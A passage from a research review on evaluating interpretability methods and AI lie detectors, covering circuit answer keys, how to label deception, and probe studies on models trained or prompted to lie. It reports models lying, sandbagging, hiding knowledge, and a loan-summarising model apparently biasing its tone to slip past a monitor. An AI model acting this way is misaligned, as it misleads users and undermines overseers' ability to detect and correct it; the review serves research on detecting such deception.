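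The faithfulness scores also favour methods that search by swapping in activations from another input, because Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with the same kind of swap. Attribution patching with average activations found far less faithful circuits in GPT-2 than the version with swaps, but it was no worse at finding the built-in circuit.

### Different circuits for the same brackets

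When researchers train a model to contain a specific circuit, there is a single correct answer to find, but ordinary training can produce very different solutions. Wen and colleagues found that their bracket models often spread attention out instead of focusing it on the top of the stack. They also proved that one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random without changing what the network does.

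Cancellation explains how this is possible. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth. In the second layer, an opening bracket contributes a vector v for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes −v. After `([]`, the total is

v(round, depth 1) + v(square, depth 2) − v(square, depth 2) = v(round, depth 1)

An attention head can weight all three tokens equally, and only the bracket that is still open remains in the sum. If several brackets are open, the MLP can select the deepest, so the network computes the top of the stack without any head attending specifically to it.

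An attention map of this network would show equal weight on all three brackets. Ablating the contribution of `[` alone might be just as misleading, because nothing would cancel its partner's −v, which could disturb the prediction. The network would then appear to rely on `[` to choose the next closing bracket, although the pair has no bearing on that choice. Ablating both contributions together would leave the sum unchanged. This problem is a practical possibility as well as a theoretical one, since Wen and colleagues' trained networks varied widely in their attention patterns, even when the researchers severely restricted the architecture.

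### Published circuits as an answer key

Most circuit studies use models whose circuits nobody designed, so the natural check is to compare results with earlier researchers' conclusions, which can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, some parts outside the well-known published circuit for the sentences about Mary and John affected the output more than some parts inside it. The first layer's MLP changed the output almost every time, but the original study had not classified it.

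*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with explanations of what the parts do. The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, along with tools for inspecting attention and patching activations. The agent designed its own experiments, described each component and grouped those with similar roles. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent's results looked competitive, but it did no better overall than a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run more experiments.

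Some disagreements arose because labels in the answer key were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The head may still behave as described on the narrower task that the label came from, but scoring against the label as ground truth would penalise the agent for a reasonable objection.

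Agreement with a published circuit can also mislead, because the agent may remember the circuit. When the researchers asked Claude about the best-known circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and it usually avoided the published terminology, so the problem would have been easy to miss. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then dropped substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence, although memory may have helped it when the noise was moderate.

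Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's predictions. They used the size of this change as the distance between each pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads are closer to others in their group than to heads outside it. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published ones between 0.02 and 0.21. The published groups are clearly better than random but not very distinct. The check tests only the grouping, so a correct group with a wrong description would still score well.

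Built-in circuits can also provide an answer key for descriptions of what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds its benchmark for agents on InterpBench, where the program specifies what each assigned part should do. The answer key therefore no longer depends on earlier researchers' judgement, but InterpBench and its programs have been public since 2024, so an agent might have memorised those too.

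## Why is deception harder to label than a board?

Researchers can always compute where the pieces are on a chessboard, even if they don't know which parts of a chess model track them. They have no comparable way to compute whether a model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires examples we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that we currently lack them.

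Some researchers want to detect strategic deception, which means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about an outcome. On a common definition, a model lies if it states something it believes is false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. A model can also deceive without lying, by stating a truth that misleads. Both definitions depend on what the model believes, and strategic deception also depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

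### Five properties of a good label

The label "there is a knight on f3" is exact and easy to produce. It depends only on the moves, so it is the same for every model, whatever the model outputs. There is also no reason for a model to misreport where the knight is.

| Property | Knight on f3 | Intent to deceive | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate | Yes | Not always, since different beliefs and goals can explain the same reply | People disagree about the right answer |
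| Available for every token | Yes | Usually one label per reply | Usually one label per statement |
| Unlimited in supply | Yes | No, each example needs checking | No, labels need human judges |
| Independent of the model's output | Yes | No, we infer intent from behaviour | Not if the label is the model's own judgement |
| No reason to misreport | Yes | No, a deceiver needs people to believe it | Doubtful, since training rewards answers that users like |

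Labelled examples of deception are much scarcer than labelled boards. The Othello researchers used a program to generate 20 million games. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half of these answers in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An AI agent wrote and revised the questions, a language model checked the answers, and the first author then went through them by hand.

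Labels for lies are also specific to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie-detecting probes on whole exchanges, each with one label. The label depends on what the model would otherwise have answered, so the same reply can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

Moral statements are hard to label even before we ask what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list "We are morally responsible for our choices" among the statements that nobody can label unambiguously. Researchers therefore train and test truth probes on settled facts. But there, "true" gets almost the same labels as "true and commonly believed", so a probe could detect either and score equally well.

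Levinstein and Herrmann found a cruder version of this problem. Their probes on LLaMA-30B classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated versions. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in sentences without "not". Researchers can add negations to the training data and use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief, but they have no agreed answer to train on for a contested moral claim.

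### A reflex, a role or a changed belief

Even when a model has clearly misled someone, it may have done so by reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. We could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching whether it changes its behaviour when its owner is obviously sceptical.

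Smith and colleagues' hardest example is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to conceal the reason, or it may simply have learned to associate some nationalities with a harsher tone. Smith and colleagues expect the latter because the task is so narrow, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

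Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, which contradicts the facts in its instructions, so the benchmark would label the reply dishonest. But Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story, so it may have been writing a character who lies without trying to deceive the reader.

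Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such instructions were likely to appear in real use. The larger, newer models mostly answered that they were implausible, and Gemini's answers often suggested that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have drawn attention to the artificiality, so this is only weak evidence about what the models represented while answering.

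A prompt may also change what the model believes, and so whether its reply is a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. It called itself Gemini again only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled jailbreaks. With the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always worked. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would not have been a lie.

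They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because, when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen", it readily stopped pretending when asked to stop role-playing. This doesn't seem decisive. Such a request cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't clearly cancel a flat statement that the model is Qwen. An obedient model that still represented itself as Gemini might behave the same way.

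A program could compute both possible boards for the models trained on two versions of Othello, and researchers could check which board each model tracked. We can also write down both candidate beliefs for Gemini, but we have no independent way to find out which one it holds.

### When does a model have a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Some critics argue that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies.

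*The MASK Benchmark* cites Othello-GPT's board as one reason to speak of models' beliefs. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a representation need not be a belief, because a belief is supposed to be true and is defective if it is false. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the information a probe extracts may not be what the model acts on. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are the opposite of what he believes.

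In a later paper, the same two philosophers set out four conditions for treating a representation as a belief. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, it should be:

- accurate, on questions where we expect the model to know the answer
- coherent, so that it survives rephrasing and fits with the model's other beliefs
- uniform, so that one method of reading it works across subjects
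- in use, so that it helps to determine the output

Each condition is a matter of degree, and the last condition is much harder to test for beliefs than for a board. If we edit a disc in Othello-GPT, the rules determine which moves should become legal. The right output after editing a belief also depends on the model's goal, since an honest model and a deceptive one can both benefit from accurate beliefs but will give different answers.

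Smith and colleagues make the same point with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of them, we can often infer the third. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea that it wants food or safety. We often know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its words, so we can't catch it doing something that contradicts them.

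Belief can still be a useful description. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 differently worded questions about the same case. The cases concerned kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

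This is good evidence that capable models have something like stable beliefs when they answer straightforwardly, but it doesn't cover the situation that matters for deception. In the Werewolf questions, for example, the model always took the viewpoint of a player who was not the werewolf, so it had no secret role to protect. Smolin and Wilder also found that, in two models, the reasoning text the model had already written accounted for about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for the same case. A belief measured in one conversation may therefore differ from the model's belief in another.

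### Counting lies instead of deception

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by labelling lies. Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, treats what a model asserts without pressure as evidence of what it believes. As *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes the labels it uses, a reply is a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Leaving out the instruction, the rule is

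lie = right answer without pressure, and wrong answer under pressure

A program can apply this rule once it has the correct answer and the model's two replies. Von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and keep the question only if the answers agree with the facts. They call the stance that the assistant takes consistently, with no incentive to lie, its "default belief". Any later reply that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the model is playing an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth. They choose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information whatever the cause.

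*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false during the conversation in which it is made. If the prompt really convinced Gemini that it was Qwen, "I am Qwen" is a lie under the looser definition, which compares the statement with the model's default belief, but not under the stricter one. The looser definition is much easier to apply, but a detector that doesn't flag Gemini's reply would be scored as wrong even though it may have read the model's state correctly.

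Measuring lies this way also leaves out some deception. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" to mislead. The model is lying, but the rule excludes the question because the model gets it wrong without pressure. The rule also misses true statements meant to mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without stating anything false.

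A label tied to one fact can miss other falsehoods in the same reply. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know of any rodents there. The model admitted that the staff knew, so the benchmark labelled the reply honest. But the model also invented the reassuring detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues found many ambiguous cases like this, though they note that such errors matter less for the benchmark's main purpose, which was to compare how honest different models are.

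They still see value in detecting known falsehoods. Models produce these far more readily than strategic deception, so examples are easier to collect. A detector might also catch a misleading but true statement if someone asks a direct follow-up question and the model has to lie to maintain the false impression. But lying is hard to label for the same reasons as deception, since a reply can be a reflex, part of a story or the result of a changed belief.

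### Looking for clearer cases

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this chain of thought contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. Replies without a written plan are harder to label. If we label them all as honest, we count any unwritten deception as honesty, and a detector that only recognises talk of deception will get a high score. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or learn to disguise it.

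Another option is to train a model organism that is meant to have a known belief and a known habit of denying it. But training a model to say that the sky is green may change its belief or only teach it a response. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They therefore trained 13 new models and looked for the belief in tasks that didn't involve direct questions about it. One model believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. Across new tasks, models with this sort of secret assumed the intended gender in 60 per cent of cases when built on one base model and 78 per cent when built on another. We shouldn't expect 100 per cent, because the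 belief was relevant to the tasks but not always needed to complete them.

This is much better evidence than a denial alone, because the translation reveals information that the model then claims not to have. It is weaker evidence of intent, because the training examples included the denials. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers must already be able to detect a hidden belief somehow to show that a model holds it, so they can only build test cases whose lies are detectable in some setting. The team confirmed the beliefs mainly by reading the chain of thought, which gave an advantage to detectors that also read it.

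Researchers could instead look for deception in ordinary use, especially by agents that can run programs or edit files. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which provides evidence that conversation lacks. But real tasks also allow more innocent explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Von Klinski and colleagues now cite an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on models that manipulated real people to advance their objectives. Such cases make the search more promising, but researchers still have to rule out other explanations for each one.

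The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that we can't find out whether it does without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail. Success would also require different deceptions to have something in common inside the model, which isn't guaranteed. A chess program can repeatedly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents "discovered attack", because its search can find each one separately.

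### What a program can still compute

Some components of a deceptive act do have good labels. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, where the chance of drawing purple is exactly 0.4. Suppose we give a model this description and ask it to play a seller who profits when customers bet on purple, and it tells a customer that the chance is 0.7.

| Question | How we can answer it |
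|---|---|
| What is the true chance? | Compute it from the contents of the urn |
| Was the model told the contents? | Check the prompt |
| Can the model work out the chance? | Ask it repeatedly under a neutral prompt and score the answers |
| Is its claim to the customer false? | Compare 0.7 with 0.4 |
| Does it believe 0.4 while claiming 0.7? | Infer it from other behaviour |
| Is it trying to make the customer bet? | No program supplies the answer |

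The first, second and fourth answers are as exact as a board label. The third is a measurement, and it could be wrong if the model also underperforms under the neutral prompt. It is still a reasonable test of knowledge for ordinary facts.

We can gather evidence about intent by changing the situation. If the seller profits from bets on yellow instead, a strategic model should understate the chance of purple. If the customer can see into the urn, the model should stop making false claims because lying would be pointless. A model that overstated the chance of purple in every version would look more like the whining dog. But a model that passed both tests might still be writing a dishonest seller's lines without itself aiming to mislead anyone.

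Games can test lie detectors without establishing the intent behind each statement. Smith and colleagues propose games in which lying helps a player to win. If the detector works, a player who has it should win more than half the time against an equally skilled player who doesn't. The program that runs the game stores every hidden role, so it can compute which claims about roles are false. A detector could still do well in Werewolf by recognising the werewolf's role instead of its lies, so it would also have to work in related games where the link between role and lying is different.

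## Do probes carry over from computed truths to lies?

A program can compute the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, as it can compute the state of a chessboard. Researchers can also train a model to give wrong answers, which resembles lying, and then check whether a probe still reads the correct answer from the model's activations.

### Alice, Bob and a wrong sum

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the prompt also contains a claimed sum, and the model answers "True" or "False". When the name is "Bob", the model is trained to answer "True" only if the claimed sum is the correct sum with its first digit increased by one.

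| Claim | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | True | False |
| 17 + 25 = 52 | False | True |
| 17 + 25 = 43 | False | False |

A program can fill in both columns. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks, which gave them 96 quirky models. Some tasks were in arithmetic, and others were about things like cities and book authors.

They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict whether the claim was correct. The correct answer and the model's answer agree on these prompts, so the probe could learn to read either. The two answers differ on Bob's prompts, where the researchers measured

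share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts. A probe that keeps tracking the truth has a share near 1, and one that reproduces Bob's mistakes has a share near 0.

The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 81 per cent for addition but 49 per cent for subtraction.

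Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on late layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's above-chance score on Alice's prompts reached 95 per cent of the best score across layers. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, so researchers could also use it when they don't know which answers are false.

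The experiment with quirky models is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving another, but it is weaker evidence about lying. A single name marks all the false answers, and nothing gives the model a reason to hide the truth. Some prompts also ask whether Bob "thinks" that a city is a capital, so the factually wrong answer may correctly report Bob's opinion.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later tested another kind of hidden knowledge in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data, then recovered the word both from the model's outputs alone and by examining its activations. Because they knew the word, they could score each guess exactly. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, the model may only have learned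 which hints to give, without representing anything as a secret.

### Two labels that agree on every honest answer

Mallen and colleagues had noticed that training a probe on honest answers doesn't determine what the probe reads. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem in a game where the model learns a secret bit. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

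| Listener | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, a probe for the secret bit and a probe for the prescribed answer have exactly the same training labels, so they are the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's two scores must satisfy

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

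Jayabahu trained one Gemma-2-9B model with rewards for playing the game well, and it gave false answers on every rival trial tested. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs. A probe could still recover the truth from the same activations. When Jayabahu trained one on both kinds of trial, with the secret bit as the label, it scored 1.000.

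The algebra is the same as for the colours in Othello. If we write each quantity as +1 or −1, with +1 for an ally, then

truth = prescribed answer × listener

The second probe's success shows that the final layer held the bit in a linear form. If the layer had held only the prescribed answer and the listener's role, each along its own direction, the probe would have failed, as the linear probes for colour did.

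The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The bit was also written in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But the models lied less reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

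Testing a probe on more honest answers doesn't show whether it works on lies. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. For each instruction, he compared a newly trained probe with a fixed probe that had been trained once under a reference instruction. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Someone who retrained the probe for each prompt might have concluded that the model's representation had changed, when much of the difference came from the probe.

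The probe that detects the truth best may also be poor at changing the model's answer. On trials with a bit of 1 in one Gemma model, adding the direction of the probe trained on both kinds of trial moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 per cent. Adding the direction from ally trials moved it between 16 and 93 per cent. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception and controlling it don't always go together.

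### A score of 0.12

Most lies have no arithmetic key. Liars' Bench, the dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. Two of the datasets come from models fine-tuned to lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give these AUROCs on the other five for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers:

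| Dataset | Lies / all replies | Benchmark's probe, layer 20 | Same recipe, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 167 / 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 134 / 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| False denials of hazardous knowledge | 139 / 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Insider trading | 423 / 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Instructed deception | 3,045 / 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the third dataset, the model claims not to know the answers to dangerous questions, even though it has been shown to know them. The benchmark's probe nearly always ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than these lies. Jayabahu's game showed that such a score doesn't mean the relevant information is missing. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 ranked the replies well, but changing the layer also reversed the ranking for insider trading, so neither layer works for every kind of lie.

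Even with a score of 0.94, the probe caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions. The lies scored higher than most honest replies in the same dataset, but the threshold was set on different text, and they all scored below it.

Al Zami and colleagues also found that a rule that ignores the activations does almost as well. It flags every reply that denies knowing the answer, which covers 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is

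(1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest replies flagged) / 2 = (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2 ≈ 0.916

A probe could score above 0.9 just by recognising the words of a denial, much as a bracket probe can rely on the current token.

One detector seems to have done this. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama play characters who deny what they know and characters who are honest about it, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. At the benchmark's threshold, this direction flagged 88 per cent of the lies, but also 95 per cent of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

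### The same sentence, true or false

To remove the wording as a cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The character-based direction scored 0.712, which is no better than random directions can do, since the range containing 95 per cent of their scores reached 0.733. Random directions can score this high probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, which leave traces in the activations.

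The researchers then built a direction for knowledge without using any lies. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded private details of real places. After every question they inserted the same denial, and they computed

knowledge direction = average activation after answerable questions − average activation after unanswerable questions

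The wording of the reply can't affect this difference, because it is the same on both sides. If the model represents whether it knows an answer, a false denial should score higher than an honest one. Each score in the table is for denials with the same wording, at the model's middle layer:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper end of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
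| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is clear for two models and marginal for Qwen. The Gemma test provides only limited evidence because it had just 34 lies and its replies shared an opening sentence rather than their whole text.

The direction may still not measure knowledge. A classifier given only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time, so the two sets also differed in style or topic. In addition, the benchmark's honest denials are about questions that do have answers, but ones the model doesn't know. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that the result is consistent with the direction measuring the model's knowledge but doesn't establish that it does. An ordinary supervised probe at the same layer did about as well on Llama (0.779), so building the direction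 without labelled lies didn't clearly improve accuracy.

They also tested the direction on the benchmark's models fine-tuned to lie, and ran the same transcripts through the original model without the fine-tuning. If the original model's activations separate lies from honest replies equally well, the difference is in the text and needn't come from anything the fine-tuned model believes. This happened with Llama versions that answer falsely when a trigger appears. For one trigger, the direction scored 0.943 in the fine-tuned model and 0.937 in the original.

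Another version of Llama hides that it knows the user's gender. The scores were 0.861 in this fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original, so the signal did depend on the fine-tuning. But it was only slightly above the random range, and the same test failed on Mistral, with a score of 0.440.

### One probe for many kinds of deception?

Most deception probes are trained on pairs of instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the model a system prompt to be honest or deceptive, followed by a reply they wrote for it. The probe is trained to classify which prompt the model received. Its input excludes the last five tokens of the reply, so it may include only "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false.

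Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' scores, and the layer for 2.7 per cent. They compared only three layers, all from about the middle of the network onwards, so this doesn't contradict the large differences between layers in Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception, and also identified the training data as the biggest difference between them.

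On ten deception datasets, the usual prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best prompt pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On a MASK dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Part of the gain from choosing a pair for each dataset must be luck, because the researchers picked each winner from dozens of probes after seeing the test scores. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that we can also choose a suitable pair in advance if we know which kind of deception to expect.

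Linear probes trained directly on each dataset separated the classes almost perfectly on nine of the ten, scoring at least 0.993. These probes may have relied on cues specific to each dataset, so their success doesn't mean that the datasets share a single direction for deception.

Jayabahu also warns that the training label records what the prompt asked for, not whether the model lied. When Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the secret bit, and so couldn't be lies about it, probes could still distinguish the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

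In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe fails to transfer because it uses the wrong part of the activations. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on a model's reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They split the activations into the 100 directions along which the training data varied most, then chose a few of these for the probes to use.

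| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen using labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

In the second row, the probe used about 15 directions for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. Its weights still came from the role-play data, so these data were enough to train a good probe once someone had picked the right directions. The directions that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations.

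Picking the right directions required labelled examples from the new dataset, which are missing when the kind of deception is unfamiliar. For the third row, a language model described each direction from the role-play examples at its two ends and judged whether the direction would generalise. This recovered 78 per cent of the possible gain for insider trading but only 25 per cent for sandbagging. The approach is promising, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one model and one source of training data.

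Some recent results are much more favourable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. One of its detectors combines linear probes from six layers, which makes the choice of layer less important.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect scores on several small models and includes a useful control for the possibility that a detector responds to wrong answers rather than to lying. Nyoma compared a model trained to answer truthfully except after a trigger word with a "naive liar" trained only on the wrong answers. The first model's activations were more varied when it gave wrong answers. A measure of how poorly eight directions summarise the activations was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher than for the naive liar.

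But in Nyoma's description of the set-up, only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, which could explain some of the difference. In another test, a probe trained on lies about geography scored 1.000 on lies about science and history. All the lies used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template. I find the score of 0.79 on identical sentences more informative than this perfect score.

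### Liars that may not believe the truth

A detector can also score badly because the model isn't lying, and Cooney and colleagues doubted that most earlier models trained to lie were lying. One of these models was trained to treat the user as female while hiding this, but on new tasks it assumed 23 per cent of the time that the user was male. If a detector missed this model's denials, the reason may be that the model had no stable belief to lie about.

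Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on prompted lies and on their own 13 models with verified beliefs. The scores are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
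| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the researchers had selected these liars for having readable beliefs. The reply probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy. The probe could still rank many of the lies correctly, but its threshold no longer separated them well from honest replies.

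To test whether training caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the instructions behind the gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the trained version. The reply probe was at chance even on the prompted version, so it doesn't seem to work for this kind of secret.

The answer key is another source of error. The hazardous questions in Liars' Bench come from an existing multiple-choice test, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of that test may be mislabelled. They had a model without safety refusals check the benchmark's wrong answers to these questions, and its answer differed from the answer key in 34 per cent of the lies and 13 per cent of the honest replies. Some of the "lies" may therefore be correct answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but the answer key's error rate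 looked similarly high in spot checks by hand.

Asking a model about itself doesn't provide a reliable answer key either. When asked about habits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to them on 17.5 to 20 per cent of questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

### Which controls carry over?

These failures closely resemble those on computed variables:

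| Problem | Computed variable | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Guessing bracket depth from the current token | Flagging every denial of knowledge |
| Wrong coordinates | Probing for black discs when the model stores "mine" | Reading the prescribed answer as the truth |
| Changed distribution | Grammar probes failing when adverbs separate subject and verb | Role-play probes failing on sandbagging |

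Researchers can find the cause more easily with brackets than with lies, because they can generate as many bracket strings as they like in which depth and token type vary independently. To separate lying from denial, they need honest and dishonest denials with the same wording, so they have to know what information the model has. Al Zami and colleagues got only 78 such lies for Llama from Liars' Bench.

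Several controls carry over with little change. We can compare a probe with random directions, with a classifier that sees only the words, and with results from the original model on the same text. We can also keep the probe fixed when we compare prompts, and leave a whole kind of lie out of its training data. These checks still need test cases with credible labels, but they don't require labels for the unfamiliar deception we eventually want to catch. They can show that a probe relies on a shortcut, but a probe that passes all of them may still be detecting something other than dishonesty.

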